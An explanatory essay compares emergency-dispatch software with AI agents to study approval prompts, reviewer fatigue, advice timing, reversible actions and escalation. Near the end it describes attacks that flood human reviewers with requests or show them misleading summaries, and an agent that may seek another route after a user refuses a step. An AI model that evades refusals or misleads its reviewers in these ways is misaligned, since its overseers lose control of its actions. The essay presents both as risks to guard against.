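Copenhagen's software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts brought no clear improvement. Testing an agent or its supervisor alone can therefore mislead about how well they will perform together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Both dispatch trials fit this pattern, since in Sweden too the software's ranking was more accurate than that of the dispatchers who used it.

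The usual way to combine an agent with human judgment is a permission request, in which the agent shows a command and waits for the user to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired for what they understood to be a coding study. In each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode, in which software checks the commands instead, blocked 937 (89%).

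The software blocked all but six of the 143 commands that testers refused. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so the human check added almost nothing in this test. But Anthropic ran the experiment to support a decision to stop asking users for approval by default. The testers were also not protecting their own work, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the software and the testers would each have blocked.

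Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, but they fit the argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) that asking more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose one system asks about every command, and its tired user blocks 5% of the dangerous ones. Another asks rarely and fails to flag half of the dangerous commands, but its alert user blocks 17% of those it does flag. The second system stops 8.5% of all dangerous commands, which is still poor but better than 5%.

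Making requests rare doesn't guarantee that people will pay attention to them either. Copenhagen's dispatchers each saw only a few alerts a month and still seem to have acted on few of them. Dispatchers also have to divide their attention between reading the screen and questioning the caller. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar conflict for users, who must pursue their own goal while judging whether each step the agent proposes is safe.

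Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This can work for a long programming task, but when an action does damage within a second, the user would step in too late.

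### When to show the advice

In Copenhagen, dispatchers may already have decided that a patient was breathing by the time an alert appeared. This suggests that AI agents should give advice before a person has formed a view, but neither dispatch trial tested that timing, and experiments in other fields have had conflicting results.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases and an AI assistant. One group saw the assistant's opinion first, and the other recorded their own before consulting it. Overall scores were similar, at 85% and 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher, although this was one of several secondary comparisons.

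Early advice is an advantage only when it is right. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a similar experiment with trainee teachers, in which half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. When the advice was wrong, trainees who had recorded their own judgement first had nearly twice the odds of reaching the right answer. When it was right, they did slightly worse, but the difference could have been chance. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found that in radiology, too, people who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was correct. Giving that answer did not make them slower.

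Whether an AI should give its advice before or after a person forms their own judgment depends on how reliable the advice is and how much time there is. A dispatcher handling a suspected cardiac arrest should see the AI's warning immediately, because the first response to it can be a harmless question about breathing. An agent that wants to delete 40 files has time to ask its user which ones are still needed before showing its own list. If it starts by asking "Delete these 40 files?", the user may never consider independently which ones to keep.

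### Unclear answers and steps that can be undone

New Orleans's voice agent returns callers to the queue for a person unless they say "yes". AI agents could apply the same rule when they ask for approval, acting only on a clear yes to the specific step. Silence or approval of a similar step an hour earlier would not count.

The rule needs to be strict because people who see AI advice rarely admit they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports one experiment in which 35% of people without AI advice declined to answer, compared with 1% of those who saw it. Offering people who saw the advice money for accuracy raised their rate only to 7%. A "not sure" button on an approval screen would probably get little use, so designers should not assume that every approval is informed.

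When no answer comes, the agent needs something safe to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that passes the case to a person after its safety check has repeatedly blocked the agent, and ends the run if nobody is available. Ending the run suits programming, where an unfinished job usually harms no one, but it would not suit an agent partway through moving a hospital's records between systems.

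Designers of automated cars have faced the same difficulty. A car that can drive itself on motorways but not everywhere has to prompt the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the driver of such a car generally has at least ten seconds to respond before it starts bringing itself to a stop. As in New Orleans, the system does not treat a lack of response as approval. But a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard, so engineers have to design and test the stop, including how fast the car brakes and how it warns the traffic behind.

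An agent needs less supervision if it acts alone only on narrow steps that it can undo. New Orleans limits its agent to calls from within 200 metres of a known crash. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, because the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions and asked only about the irreversible ones would make about four requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, proposes stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for irreversible actions.

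The 0.8% figure may be too optimistic because it comes from a language model's judgement of single actions. An agent might copy a customer list to a shared folder and later make that folder public. Someone can reverse both steps but can't undo the disclosure. A reversible mistake also stays in place until someone notices it and can correct it. A dispatcher can undo a transfer to a nurse line by sending an ambulance, but the ambulance may arrive too late, as in Pamela Hogan's case in Seattle.

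### More evidence for withholding help than for sending it

Missing an emergency does far more harm than sending an unneeded response, so a prompt to withhold help needs much stronger evidence than an alert to send it. The same is true for agents that sort messages, fraud reports or medical test results. If an agent closes a real report, a person may never see it, whereas passing on a false one wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

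An agent might sort warnings about possible break-ins to a company's network. If wrongly closing a warning does 100 times as much harm as passing on a false one, the agent should pass on any warning with more than about a 1% chance of being real. On a busy day this could overwhelm the analysts, and their attention would then decline, as the testers' did in Anthropic's experiment.

An agent can reduce the load without ignoring weak signals by checking them before it escalates. In dispatch, a doubtful cardiac arrest alert can justify another question about breathing even when it is too weak to justify sending an ambulance and a physician. An agent handling a security warning could likewise check whether a suspicious login came from the employee's usual laptop, and close the warning only if it clearly did.

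### What to pass on and what to learn afterwards

A person who receives a case from software needs to know what has happened so far. In Snohomish County, the dispatcher receives the voice agent's transcript and the caller's location along with the call. AI agents' permission requests often give the user much less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A short command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

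Even a full description of the command may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere in the task. This could help explain why Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. A plan shows what the agent intends to do overall, which a user can judge without understanding every command. However, users may also reject plans because they prefer another approach, and most commands are probably harmless.

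A useful request would state the goal, the evidence for the proposed step, the step's effect, how to undo it and when the agent needs an answer. A yes-or-no question is the wrong format if the supervisor has to supply information or change the step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents uses a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a "return of control" when the person needs to edit the details or add context.

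People can learn when to trust an agent only if they find out how its decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only 10 of the 74 told participants the correct answer after each case. Those studies tended to report better joint human–AI performance, especially when the AI also explained its advice. Explanations without this feedback were associated with worse joint performance. None of the studies randomly assigned the feedback, so other differences between them may explain these results.

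People do not seem to learn much from advice alone. Spangler and colleagues tested whether Swedish dispatchers' unaided choices improved as they gained experience with the software's rankings, and found no change over nearly four years. Copenhagen's dispatchers got no structured feedback on which alerts had been right, and Seattle does not track callers after transferring them.

The software has a similar problem. In the system that Saketos and colleagues model, people learn the correct answer only when the software defers, because nobody checks the answers it gives by itself. If it becomes too confident about one kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and the mistake goes undetected. Their method assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows, so the software defers more until enough cases have been reviewed. A company could also send a small random share of the agent's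 independent decisions to a reviewer. This would take some time, but it would measure the errors the agent makes when it doesn't defer.

### An urgent step and a slow supervisor

Suppose an agent looks after an online shop's computers at night. At 2 a.m. it detects that someone is copying the customer database to an unfamiliar address. It estimates a 70% chance of theft and a 30% chance that a colleague has set up a new backup. Its supervisor usually takes 20 minutes to answer at this hour.

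Shutting down the server would stop the copying but permanently lose the orders in progress. Blocking the one connection would interrupt the copying and leave the shop running, and anyone on the staff could undo the block. The figures below are invented. Theft does 5 units of harm a minute, and taking up the supervisor's time counts as 1 unit.

| Choice | Cost if it is theft | Cost if it is a backup | Average cost at 70% chance of theft | Average cost at 20% chance of theft |
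|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the server | 10 | 40 | 19 | 34 |
| Ask, and wait 20 minutes | 101 | 1 | 71 | 21 |
| Block the connection, then ask | 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

If the agent could only shut down the server or wait, the better choice would depend on the length of the wait. Waiting adds a loss of 3.5 units a minute on average, plus 1 for the supervisor's time, so shutting down becomes better once the expected wait passes about five minutes. Under this formula, shutting down, though drastic, is the better choice when the wait is 20 minutes.

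That conclusion depends on the 70% estimate, and agents tend to be overconfident. If the true chance of theft is 20%, shutting down the server is worse than waiting. Blocking the connection is the best choice at either probability, so the agent can do that without knowing exactly how reliable its estimate is.

The agent should then tell the supervisor what it saw, that it has blocked the connection but the server is still running, and how to remove the block. If the supervisor doesn't reply within 20 minutes, the agent should keep the block in place and call the next person on the list. The lack of a reply doesn't make theft more likely, and the block has already removed most of the urgency. The agent should reconsider if it finds new evidence, such as a second copy starting from another machine.

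Stopping would be the wrong default for the agent here, because the copying would continue. The company also has to decide in advance that the agent may block connections by itself but may not shut down servers, because there may be nobody to ask at 2 a.m.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Risk is easier to estimate in dispatch than for AI agents. The researchers in Copenhagen knew what share of calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so they could work out how many false alerts to expect. No one has a comparable figure for how often an agent's command will do serious damage, because that depends on the task, the tools and the permissions, and can change with each new model. Anthropic gave every tester one dangerous command, which is probably far more than most users see in a normal session. Formulas that weigh one kind of error against another are therefore harder to apply to agents than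 the rules about clear approval and reversible steps, which don't require knowing the exact probability.

A cardiac arrest alert is also either right or wrong, and can be checked later against a national registry. Agents can often complete a task in many ways, so *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that single steps have no clear right answer and trains agents to predict whether the whole task will succeed. This prediction is useful, but a 60% chance of success doesn't indicate whether the danger lies in the next step or a later one, or whether asking a supervisor would reduce it.

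Agents also have to cope with deliberate deception, which is rare in a call about a collapsed relative. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. An agent that passes on context could then spread the attacker's version of events, so a reviewer would need to see some of the original evidence as well as the agent's account.

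Dispatch software does nothing more when a dispatcher ignores an alert, but an AI agent may look for another way to do what its user refused. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had turned down several of an agent's requests and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit. A refusal therefore needs to cover the goal as well as the specific command, so the user has to be able to explain why they refused.

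Other differences make agents easier to manage. Developers can test an agent thousands of times on a copy of a system without endangering anyone, whereas collecting 654 cardiac arrests in Copenhagen took 16 months of real emergencies. Most agent tasks can also wait. A programming agent can leave a question for its user and work on something else, so the delay does little harm and it can reasonably ask more often than dispatch software could. The lessons from emergency calls apply most directly to agents that monitor things that keep changing while the agent waits, such as payments, power supplies or patients.
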